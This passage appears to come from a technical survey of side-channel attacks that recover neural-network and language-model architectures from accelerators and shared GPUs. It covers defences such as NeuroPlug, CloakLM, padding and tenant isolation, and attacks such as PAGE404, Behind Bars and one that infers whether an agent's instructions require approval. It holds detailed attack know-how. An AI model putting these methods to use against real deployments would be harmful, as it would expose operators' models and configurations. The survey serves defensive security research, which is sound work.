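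Multiplication does not stop an attacker from averaging measurements. For a given input, C is fixed, so enough runs reveal CX exactly. C is better understood as another static secret. It depends on the weights and the data rather than on anyone's choice, so the chip's designers do not know it and cannot leak it. Small changes to the input either leave C unchanged or alter it in a way the attacker can't predict.

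N has a fixed part and a part that varies between runs. The settings for both are part of the model's encryption key instead of the hardware, and the owner can replace them if they leak.

NeuroPlug also changes the order of the data, because compressing a layer would not help much if the attacker could still see where it began and how long it took. The accelerator divides each feature map into tiles and arranges them along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through every tile. The curve covers all the channels at one position, then moves along the row and on to the next row. The accelerator compresses consecutive tiles and packs them into 60 KB bins, sometimes leaving space empty. It reads or writes a whole bin at a time and spends as long on each as it would on a bin with the maximum number of tiles.

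For example, the 802,816 values in the first ResNet-18 feature map take up about 803 KB at one byte each. They fill four bins when compressed to a quarter of that size. An attacker who counts four bins and knows only the usual range of compression would put the original size between 270 KB and 9.6 MB, even if the bins had no empty space.

The first layer and skip connections remain more exposed. The attacker knows the input image and might work out how well it compresses, so NeuroPlug mixes dummy data into the first layer. A skip connection shows up as a second reading of earlier bins, though the attacker would find it hard to tell which layer the bins came from.

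### How well NeuroPlug did in its own tests

Shrivastava and Sarangi measure protection by the number of guesses an attacker needs to find the size of every layer. For each layer, the attacker ranks the possible sizes from most to least likely, and the rank of the true size is the number of guesses needed. They calculate the likelihoods with the Mellin transform, which is suited to products of random quantities. They multiply the ranks of all the layers because the attacker can check a guess only by training the whole network.

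For VGG-16, this gives about 10⁷⁰ combinations, compared with 10²⁶ for the same added noise without compression, so compression enlarges the search by a factor of about 10⁴⁴. *NeuroPlug* states in its introduction that the increase is about 10⁷⁰ times, which appears to be the total instead. The figure for ResNet-18 is 10¹⁹⁶, or nearly 80 billion guesses for each of 18 layers, which is hard to reconcile with feature maps of at most 802,816 values.

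They also trained the nine best designs an attacker could infer, which reached 10% to 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared these with randomly generated networks, but an attacker could do better with ResNet-18, a public design that reached about 90% in the same paper.

Further tests compared the leaked data with random data. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Read-write distance is the amount of data the chip accesses between writing a value and reading it back.

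| Defence | Traffic: mutual information | Traffic: correlation | Read-write distance: mutual information | Read-write distance: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.859 | 0.807 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.635 | 0.781 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.243 | 0.456 | 0.289 |
| Random data | 0.234 | 0.211 | 0.324 | 0.298 |

NeuroPlug leaks much less than the other two. Its correlations are close to those of random data, but its mutual information for traffic is nearly twice that of random data, so some signal remains. In a separate test against HuffDuff, 2,048 traces also passed a check for random ordering. Attacks on other defences used up to 60,000 traces, which would make the error of an average about five times smaller.

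In simulation, NeuroPlug was 15.48% faster than DNNCloak and almost as fast as an unprotected accelerator without compression. As with DNNCloak, the saving offsets the defence's overhead. Compression made an unprotected accelerator 2.52 times as fast, so NeuroPlug loses most of the possible speedup. The extra circuits take up about 1.6 mm², compared with 5.5 mm² for the accelerator they were designed for.

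### Guessing among real designs

A large number of possible designs has offered little protection in the past. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack on networks running on ordinary processors. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attack reduced the number of possible designs for VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16, and for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512.

The attack works because the sizes of neighbouring layers constrain each other. The processor turns each convolution into a multiplication of two matrices, and the attacker infers their dimensions from the cache. When one layer feeds directly into the next, the number of rows in the second layer's input matrix equals the number of rows in the first layer's output matrix times the square of the filter width. If the row counts are 64 and 576, the ratio is 9 and the filter is 3 × 3. If they are 64 and 512, the ratio is 8, which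 is not a square, so the two layers can't be directly connected. Repetition also helps the attacker, since every VGG network has five blocks that each repeat one type of layer.

NeuroPlug's measure improves on a raw count because it ranks sizes by likelihood. But it assumes the attacker knows only the usual range of compression ratios and the rule about square factors, and it treats each layer independently. In real networks, an attacker can infer a lot about one layer's size from the size of the layer before it. In VGG networks, for example, the number of output channels never falls from one convolution to the next.

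An attacker can also guess the whole network instead of inferring it layer by layer. If the victim is one of 1,000 published designs, 1,000 guesses are enough, however many combinations of layer sizes would fit the trace. The attacker could run each design on the same type of accelerator with many random keys and see which one produces numbers of bins similar to the victim's. Shrivastava and Sarangi did not try this.

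The size of the search matters more for a design unlike any published one, and such designs are also the most worth stealing. Even then, an attacker needs only a design that works as well as the victim's, and there may be many of these among the 10⁷⁰ candidates.

In a more direct test, the attacker would receive traces from one of two plausible networks and have to identify which was running. In the example at the start of this section, the dummy writes bring the total to between 802,816 and 1,202,816. A layer half the size, with the same noise, would total between 401,408 and 801,408. The ranges do not overlap, so the attacker could tell the layers apart from a single run.

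### From accelerators to GPUs

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the six attacks or to break NeuroPlug. Recent work on secure accelerators has focused on the overhead of encrypting data and checking it for tampering. *SeDA* (2025) reports cutting that overhead by about 12%. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) traces part of the overhead to a mismatch between the blocks of data the hardware checks and the tiles it computes on. None of this work hides addresses or timing, so the architecture stays as visible as before.

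The averaging argument applies to GPUs because a network on a shared GPU may serve thousands of requests an hour, and a co-located observer can record them all. Averaging would not remove errors that persist from run to run, such as the slowdown from another program that is always busy. A defender could compile several disguised versions of the network and pick one at random for each request, but the attacker could sort the traces by version and average each group. With ten versions, the attacker would need about ten times as many runs.

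NeuroPlug's defence is harder to transfer to an ordinary GPU because it depends on circuits that compress the data and on an accelerator that spends the same time on every bin. GPU kernels run for different lengths of time. Software could compress the feature maps, but this would take time, and the observer could still measure how long each kernel ran. Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude power, heat and electromagnetic emissions from their threat model. They also consider cache attacks irrelevant because their accelerator does not use the processor's caches, but in Li and colleagues' GPU tests, cache counters revealed more than any other measurement.

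They also published no results for transformers, arguing that models this large have a massive search space and are very hard to attack physically. GPU attackers have avoided both problems by picking the model from a list of candidates. *Energon* (2025) identified a transformer's family with over 89% accuracy from GPU power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models on NVIDIA's GH200, a chip that joins a processor and a GPU. From delays in moving data between the two, they identified the running model with up to 94% accuracy, or 72% when they trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's. They propose giving each tenant a separate share of the hardware counters and driver capacity, which would remove the signal instead of adding noise to it.

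## 2025 to 2026: hiding large language models on shared GPUs

The defences described so far mostly disguised image classifiers, whose layers vary in type and size. The transformer behind a large language model repeats one kind of block dozens of times, and most developers follow published templates for that block, so an observer has less to find out. The remaining unknowns are the number of blocks (depth), the number of channels they carry (width), the number of experts in models that have them, and often simply which known model is running.

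### The trace of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, running every block again for each token. A key-value cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe prefill as a few long kernels limited by arithmetic speed, and decoding as many short kernels limited by memory speed.

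This repetition gives an observer many samples. A model with 80 blocks that writes a 500-token answer runs its block 40,000 times. If the defender added fresh random noise of 10% to each run, an observer who could time individual blocks would average it down to about 0.05% by the end of the answer.

Decoding time also reveals the model's size. For each token, the GPU must read every weight it uses from memory. A model that uses 70 GB of weights on a GPU that reads 3.5 TB a second therefore needs at least 20 milliseconds per token, and a model half that size needs at least 10. An observer who knows which GPU runs the model can estimate the model's size from the time per token, although splitting the model over several GPUs makes the estimate less precise.

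Some attacks already recover more than a model's name. *Energon* reports accurately classifying the number of layers and attention heads in several language models from GPU power and temperature readings. For transformers that classify images, it predicted the number of heads with 100% accuracy, and adversarial inputs made with the resulting substitute models fooled the victim models 93% of the time.

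### Naming a model from another partition

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into up to seven instances. Each has its own processors, its own part of the L2 cache and its own memory channels, so a spy in one instance should learn nothing about the others. Two recent attacks nevertheless identify language models from a different instance.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found that launching a kernel on an H100 triggers a memory barrier, an operation that keeps memory accesses in order. The barrier also affects the caches of other instances, where it temporarily slows one type of load instruction. A spy can detect the victim's kernel launches by repeatedly timing this instruction. Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, so the spy can tell them apart. It can also distinguish prefill from decoding and estimate the number of tokens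 in each.

The PAGE404 attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues instead uses the driver, which all tenants share. On a GH200, the driver moves a 64 KB page from the processor's memory to the GPU's once the GPU has accessed it 256 times. The spy keeps triggering these moves and counts how many more accesses it can make before each move finishes, normally 20 to 30. The count rises when the victim's activity keeps the driver busy.

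The attack was up to 94% accurate, but all 20 models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the recordings included each program's startup. The test across two cloud providers relied on the burst of activity while the model loaded, so an observer who starts recording after loading has less information.

The classifier also needs example traces of every candidate model, so it can recognise a public model but can't determine the depth or width of an unpublished one. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse. That answer is reasonable if a company is hiding a new design, but weaker if it wants to hide which public model it uses.

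Nazaraliyev and colleagues proposed splitting the counters and driver between tenants as a defence, but did not build or time it. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. The researchers also warn that the delays might move to the software that manages those drivers. GPUGuard, the earlier contention detector, would probably miss this attacker because it relies on performance counters that MIG keeps separate for each instance.

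### When the trace depends on the text

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each block contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the GPU's work depends on the text as well as the architecture.

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this in *PolicySniff* to learn whether an AI agent's instructions told it to ask for approval before consequential actions. They observed Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by running Kim and colleagues' time-slice program on the same A100 GPU. The model had processed the instruction before the recording began, so the text it handled during the attack was the same whether or not approval was required. The stored instruction still affected which experts the router chose, and this changed the running time because the serving software ran each chosen expert separately.

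In the main test, the spy identified the setting with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The spy had to record both settings on the exact task beforehand and know the order of the requests. It also raised the victim's median latency from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Longer pauses between measurements reduced latency to 3.8 seconds but also reduced accuracy to 62.5%.

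The attack uses timing to distinguish two settings that share the same model and differ in one sentence, but it does not recover an architecture. The dependence on text can help hide an architecture by adding natural variation to the trace, but software that runs experts separately may also let an observer count how many are active in each block.

Fu and colleagues examined three ways to remove the signal. One was to make every slot in the trace equally active. They tested this by replaying the expert choices on an FPGA and measuring its power use. Averaged over five requests, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 52.8%, close to guessing. The replay took no longer, but it used about 108% more active cycles.

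Another option was to use software that combines the experts' work into a fixed sequence of kernels. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, all 360 decoding steps they recorded launched the same 216 kernels. However, they did not run their attack against vLLM, and they recorded only decoding, whereas their attack relied on observing prefill.

They also removed the approval rule from the model and had a separate trusted program apply it afterwards. In the cases where the attack gave an answer, its accuracy fell from 95.83% to 47.37%. This defense works for an instruction because the model can run without it, but a defender cannot remove the architecture from the computation in the same way.

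### A neighbour on a different GPU

Customers who each have a whole GPU can still share other parts of the server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed the spy and the victim on separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs exchanged data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller.

When a GPU writes to main memory, a translation unit looks up the physical address of each page. Writing to many pages causes more lookups, which compete with the spy's reads. At a fixed rate of 4 GB a second, writes spread over a large region slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small region did not slow them. The slowdown disappeared when Song and colleagues turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

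The victims were language models that kept part of their data in main memory because it did not fit on the GPU. The spy ranked the lengths of their answers by the length of each burst of activity. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.998 when the experimenters set the answer lengths and the spy could separate the requests cleanly, and 0.71 to 0.80 with natural answers. On the three larger models, the full attack worked in six of nine fresh runs. The spy could sometimes also detect refusals, but only if the model's refusals were shorter than its answers.

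None of this reveals the layers. Song and colleagues used a classifier to tell five sizes of memory region apart, and it was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is much too coarse to recover a layer's dimensions.

Song and colleagues also tested an ordinary serving system, vLLM, with an add-on that moves its key-value cache to main memory in short bursts. The spy also did no better than chance here, even with 48 requests running together. They put the threshold for leakage at an average of about 2 GB a second. But on another machine, they detected a model that wrote less than 1 GB a second, so 2 GB a second is not a safe limit on every machine.

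The researchers tested two defences. In the first, the victim pads the memory it touches to a constant amount, whatever it is doing. They retrained the attacker on protected traces, which few of the earlier studies did. Its accuracy at telling two memory patterns apart fell from 96% to 70% with padding to 64 MB, and to 47% with padding to 256 MB. They did not measure how much this slows a real model. The second defence puts the two customers on different memory controllers. This cut the delay that the victim caused from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3, but it gives an operator less freedom in where to place jobs.

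### Batching, fusion and recorded sequences

Most of these attacks targeted a model that handled one request at a time. A busy server processes many requests at once, so the work in each kernel depends on how many requests are active and how long they are. When two answers overlapped in Song and colleagues' test, the spy found only two bursts of activity in 60 requests. The published accuracies therefore probably overstate what an observer would achieve on a busy server.

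Batching hides individual requests better than it hides the model's architecture. The model still runs the same number of blocks for each token and reads its weights at least once per step, regardless of batch size. An observer could wait for quiet periods and estimate the model's size from the shortest steps.

Serving software also fuses more operations than the compilers of 2021 did. Fused attention kernels work on small tiles and never write the full set of attention scores to memory. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens and 64 attention heads, each block produces 4.3 billion scores, which would take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each. Fusion leaves fewer kernels in the trace and gives the defender fewer options. Limiting fusion slowed Li and colleagues' convolutions by about 15%, but here it would require writing and rereading gigabytes of scores in every block.

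Many servers also use CUDA Graphs, which lets the CPU record a sequence of kernels once and replay it with one command instead of launching each kernel separately. *CloakLM* argues that this leaves no trace of the order in which layers run, but does not measure it. Replay probably weakens attacks that detect launches or driver activity. But the kernels still run one after another on the GPU, with the same durations and memory traffic, so an observer could still detect them by measuring these effects.

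A recorded sequence is also the same every time, which helps an attacker recognise the model. For example, Fu and colleagues recorded 216 kernels. If every block launches the same number of kernels, and we ignore the few that run before and after the blocks, the model could have 24 blocks of nine kernels, 27 of eight, 36 of six or 54 of four, among other combinations. To disguise each request differently, a defender would have to record several versions and switch between them.

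### CloakLM: scattering the weights

*CloakLM* protects language models on rented GPUs from attackers who capture raw data from the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. It responds to two earlier attacks. Hermes rebuilds a network from the traffic on the link, and TunnelS copies the GPU's memory while the link is idle. Both depend on how serving software normally loads a model, which is to load the layers in order and put each one in a continuous stretch of memory.

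The defence has three parts. It fills idle capacity on the link with harmless reads and writes. It loads the layers in a random order and gives them random virtual addresses (the addresses programs use). It also scatters each layer's weights over the GPU's physical memory in 2 MB pages, and can rearrange the pages while the model is in service. The GPU translates virtual addresses to physical ones automatically, so the kernels run unchanged.

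The tests used L40S GPUs with 46 GB of memory each. The table gives the share of address ranges that were in contiguous physical memory, and the time the defence added.

| Model | GPUs | Continuous memory, before | Continuous memory, after | Extra loading time | Time to rearrange pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 91.41% | 2.38% | 9.1 s | 1.58 s |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 1 | 95.57% | 1.57% | 16.1 s | 1.61 s |
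| Qwen 3 mixture of experts, 30 billion | 2 | not reported | not reported | 35.5 s | 2.95 s |

Between rearrangements, the defence did not measurably slow prefill or decoding. CloakLM calls the overhead of rearranging negligible at once per 1,000 steps and reports stable performance at once per 1,500. The overhead depends on how long a step takes. If each step took 20 milliseconds, 1,500 steps would take 30 seconds, and a 1.58-second pause to rearrange would add about 5%. Requests that arrived during the pause would also have to wait. Rearranging the pages only once, at loading, avoids both delays.

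The memory-copying attack rebuilt unprotected models of up to 11 GB within about eight hours, but it could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time when CloakLM was in use. The attack joins adjacent memory pages into pieces, then tries different orders of the pieces until the model gives a known correct answer. CloakLM scatters the pages, so 64 MB consists of 32 separate pieces, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

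Pages from the same weight matrix may have similar statistics, so a cleverer attacker could use those to sort the pages into groups before trying the orders. CloakLM did not test this attack.

The evidence on link traffic is more limited. Hermes needs special hardware, so the test emulated that hardware. The victim was a small two-class image classifier rather than a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

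The order of the layers matters less in a transformer, because the blocks all have the same shape. An attacker who sees 32 weight matrices of each size cross the link can infer that the model has 32 blocks, whatever order they arrive in. The matrix sizes also limit the model's possible widths. The added traffic might hide some of this, but CloakLM did not measure how much of a transformer's architecture stayed visible.

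The added traffic also slows theft. Copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. The delay alone would hardly stop a thief, since the weights may stay on the GPU for weeks. It helps more if the pages are also rearranged regularly. If they moved every 30 seconds, an eight-minute copy would mix pages from about 16 different layouts.

CloakLM does not hide the architecture from an observer who measures time. The model runs the same kernels in the same order, and they were found to take just as long as before, which suggests that their timing trace is also unchanged. CloakLM does not aim to prevent timing attacks, on the grounds that they reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. Its tests assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

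### What padding a transformer would cost

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an execution disguise like NeurObfuscator's on a language model. The nearest proposal, in *Energon*, is to make several smaller versions of a model through pruning and distillation and pick one at random for each request. These versions would not give exactly the same answers as the original, the operator would have to store them all, and an attacker could still sort the traces by version.

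Other recent work on obfuscating language models protects data instead of the trace. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) sends part of a model's work to an untrusted GPU. It scrambles the model's internal values with a new secret transformation for each batch, so the GPU never handles the originals. The GPU still does the heavy computation, so the model's structure probably remains visible in the timing. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* also doesn't cover hardware side channels, but it found that changing the secret more often can make the weights easier to extract.

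The component techniques for disguising a model's execution already exist. For example, a defender could give every model the same depth by adding Gesmundo and Maile's transformer blocks, which leave their input unchanged whatever the activation function.

Decoding time depends mainly on how much the GPU reads from memory, so the overhead of padding is easy to estimate for decoding. The figures in the rest of this padding example are calculated for illustration, not measured. Padding a model from 80 to 100 equal blocks adds 20/80, or 25%, to both decoding time and weight storage. The overhead is much larger for a shallow model, as the table shows.

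| True depth | Extra time when padded to 100 blocks | Extra time when padded to the next multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 213% | 25% |
| 48 | 108% | 25% |
| 64 | 56% | 25% |
| 80 | 25% | 0% |
| 96 | 4% | 4% |

With a fixed ceiling of 100, every model gives the same block count, so even an attacker who knows the method and retrains on padded models learns only that the true depth is at most 100. Rounding up to a multiple of 20 adds less time but lets the attacker narrow the true depth to 20 possible values.

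On a busy server, padding can reduce throughput by more than the increase in latency suggests. Suppose a GPU with 80 GB of memory holds 40 GB of weights and 40 GB of key-value cache, enough for 100 requests. Padding the model from 80 blocks to 100 increases the weights to 50 GB and leaves 30 GB for the cache. Each request now needs 0.5 GB of cache instead of 0.4, so only 60 requests fit. The GPU still reads 80 GB per step, so each step takes as long as before but produces 60 tokens instead of 100, a 40% drop in throughput.

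The defender could avoid the extra storage by running a real block a second time, with its existing weights and cache, and discarding the result. All 100 requests would still fit in memory, but each step would read 100 GB instead of 80 GB, and throughput would fall by 20%. A block in this example has 0.5 GB of weights, ten times the 50 MB L2 cache of an H100, so the GPU would have to fetch nearly all of them from memory again, and the false block should take about as long as a real one. However, an observer who could see memory addresses would notice the repetition.

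Padding the depth leaves the width visible. If only one well-known model has blocks of that width, the attacker can guess the true depth from that model's published architecture. Hiding the width as well adds more overhead, because the number of weights in a block grows roughly with the square of its width. Widening every layer by 25% adds about 56% more weights, and also adding 25% more blocks nearly doubles the weights the GPU must read for each token. Padding therefore makes most sense for an operator who has several models of similar size and wants to hide which one is running.

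### Keeping other tenants away

An operator can instead limit what an observer shares with the model. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it blocks | What can still leak | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG partitions | The time-slice spy, which detected no activity from a neighbouring instance | Kernel launches and driver delays, which identify known models | Not measured in these studies |
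| A separate GPU | Spies that need to share the GPU | Answer lengths, for models that write steadily to main memory | Unused capacity if the model does not fill the GPU |
| Separate GPUs and memory controllers | Nearly all of the main-memory signal | Other shared parts of the server | Not measured |
| Confidential computing | Reading data on the PCIe link, and access by the cloud operator's software | Timing, and data in GPU memory for an attacker with physical access | About 10–20% more latency |

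Sharing a GPU through software separates programs less than MIG does. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on a GPU together instead of taking turns, but Kim and colleagues found that their spy program could still observe time slices when the service was on.

Confidential computing encrypts data on its way to the GPU and uses hardware checks to keep other software out. The latency figure comes from two earlier studies that *CloakLM* cites. *CloakLM* notes that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and that when a model is spread over several machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection.

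Encryption does not change how long a kernel runs, so confidential computing does not hide the timing of a model's layers. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) list two open problems: side-channel leakage during token generation and the overhead of protected GPUs for large models. When Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, NVIDIA had not released the driver that combines confidential computing with MIG. A protected model therefore had to occupy at least one whole GPU, which also prevented an observer from sharing it.

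A separate GPU may cost nothing extra for the largest models. CloakLM notes that they usually fill whole machines anyway, so no other user's program runs beside them. Disguising the execution is more useful for smaller models that share a GPU to save money, but a 25% overhead is also hardest to justify for those models.
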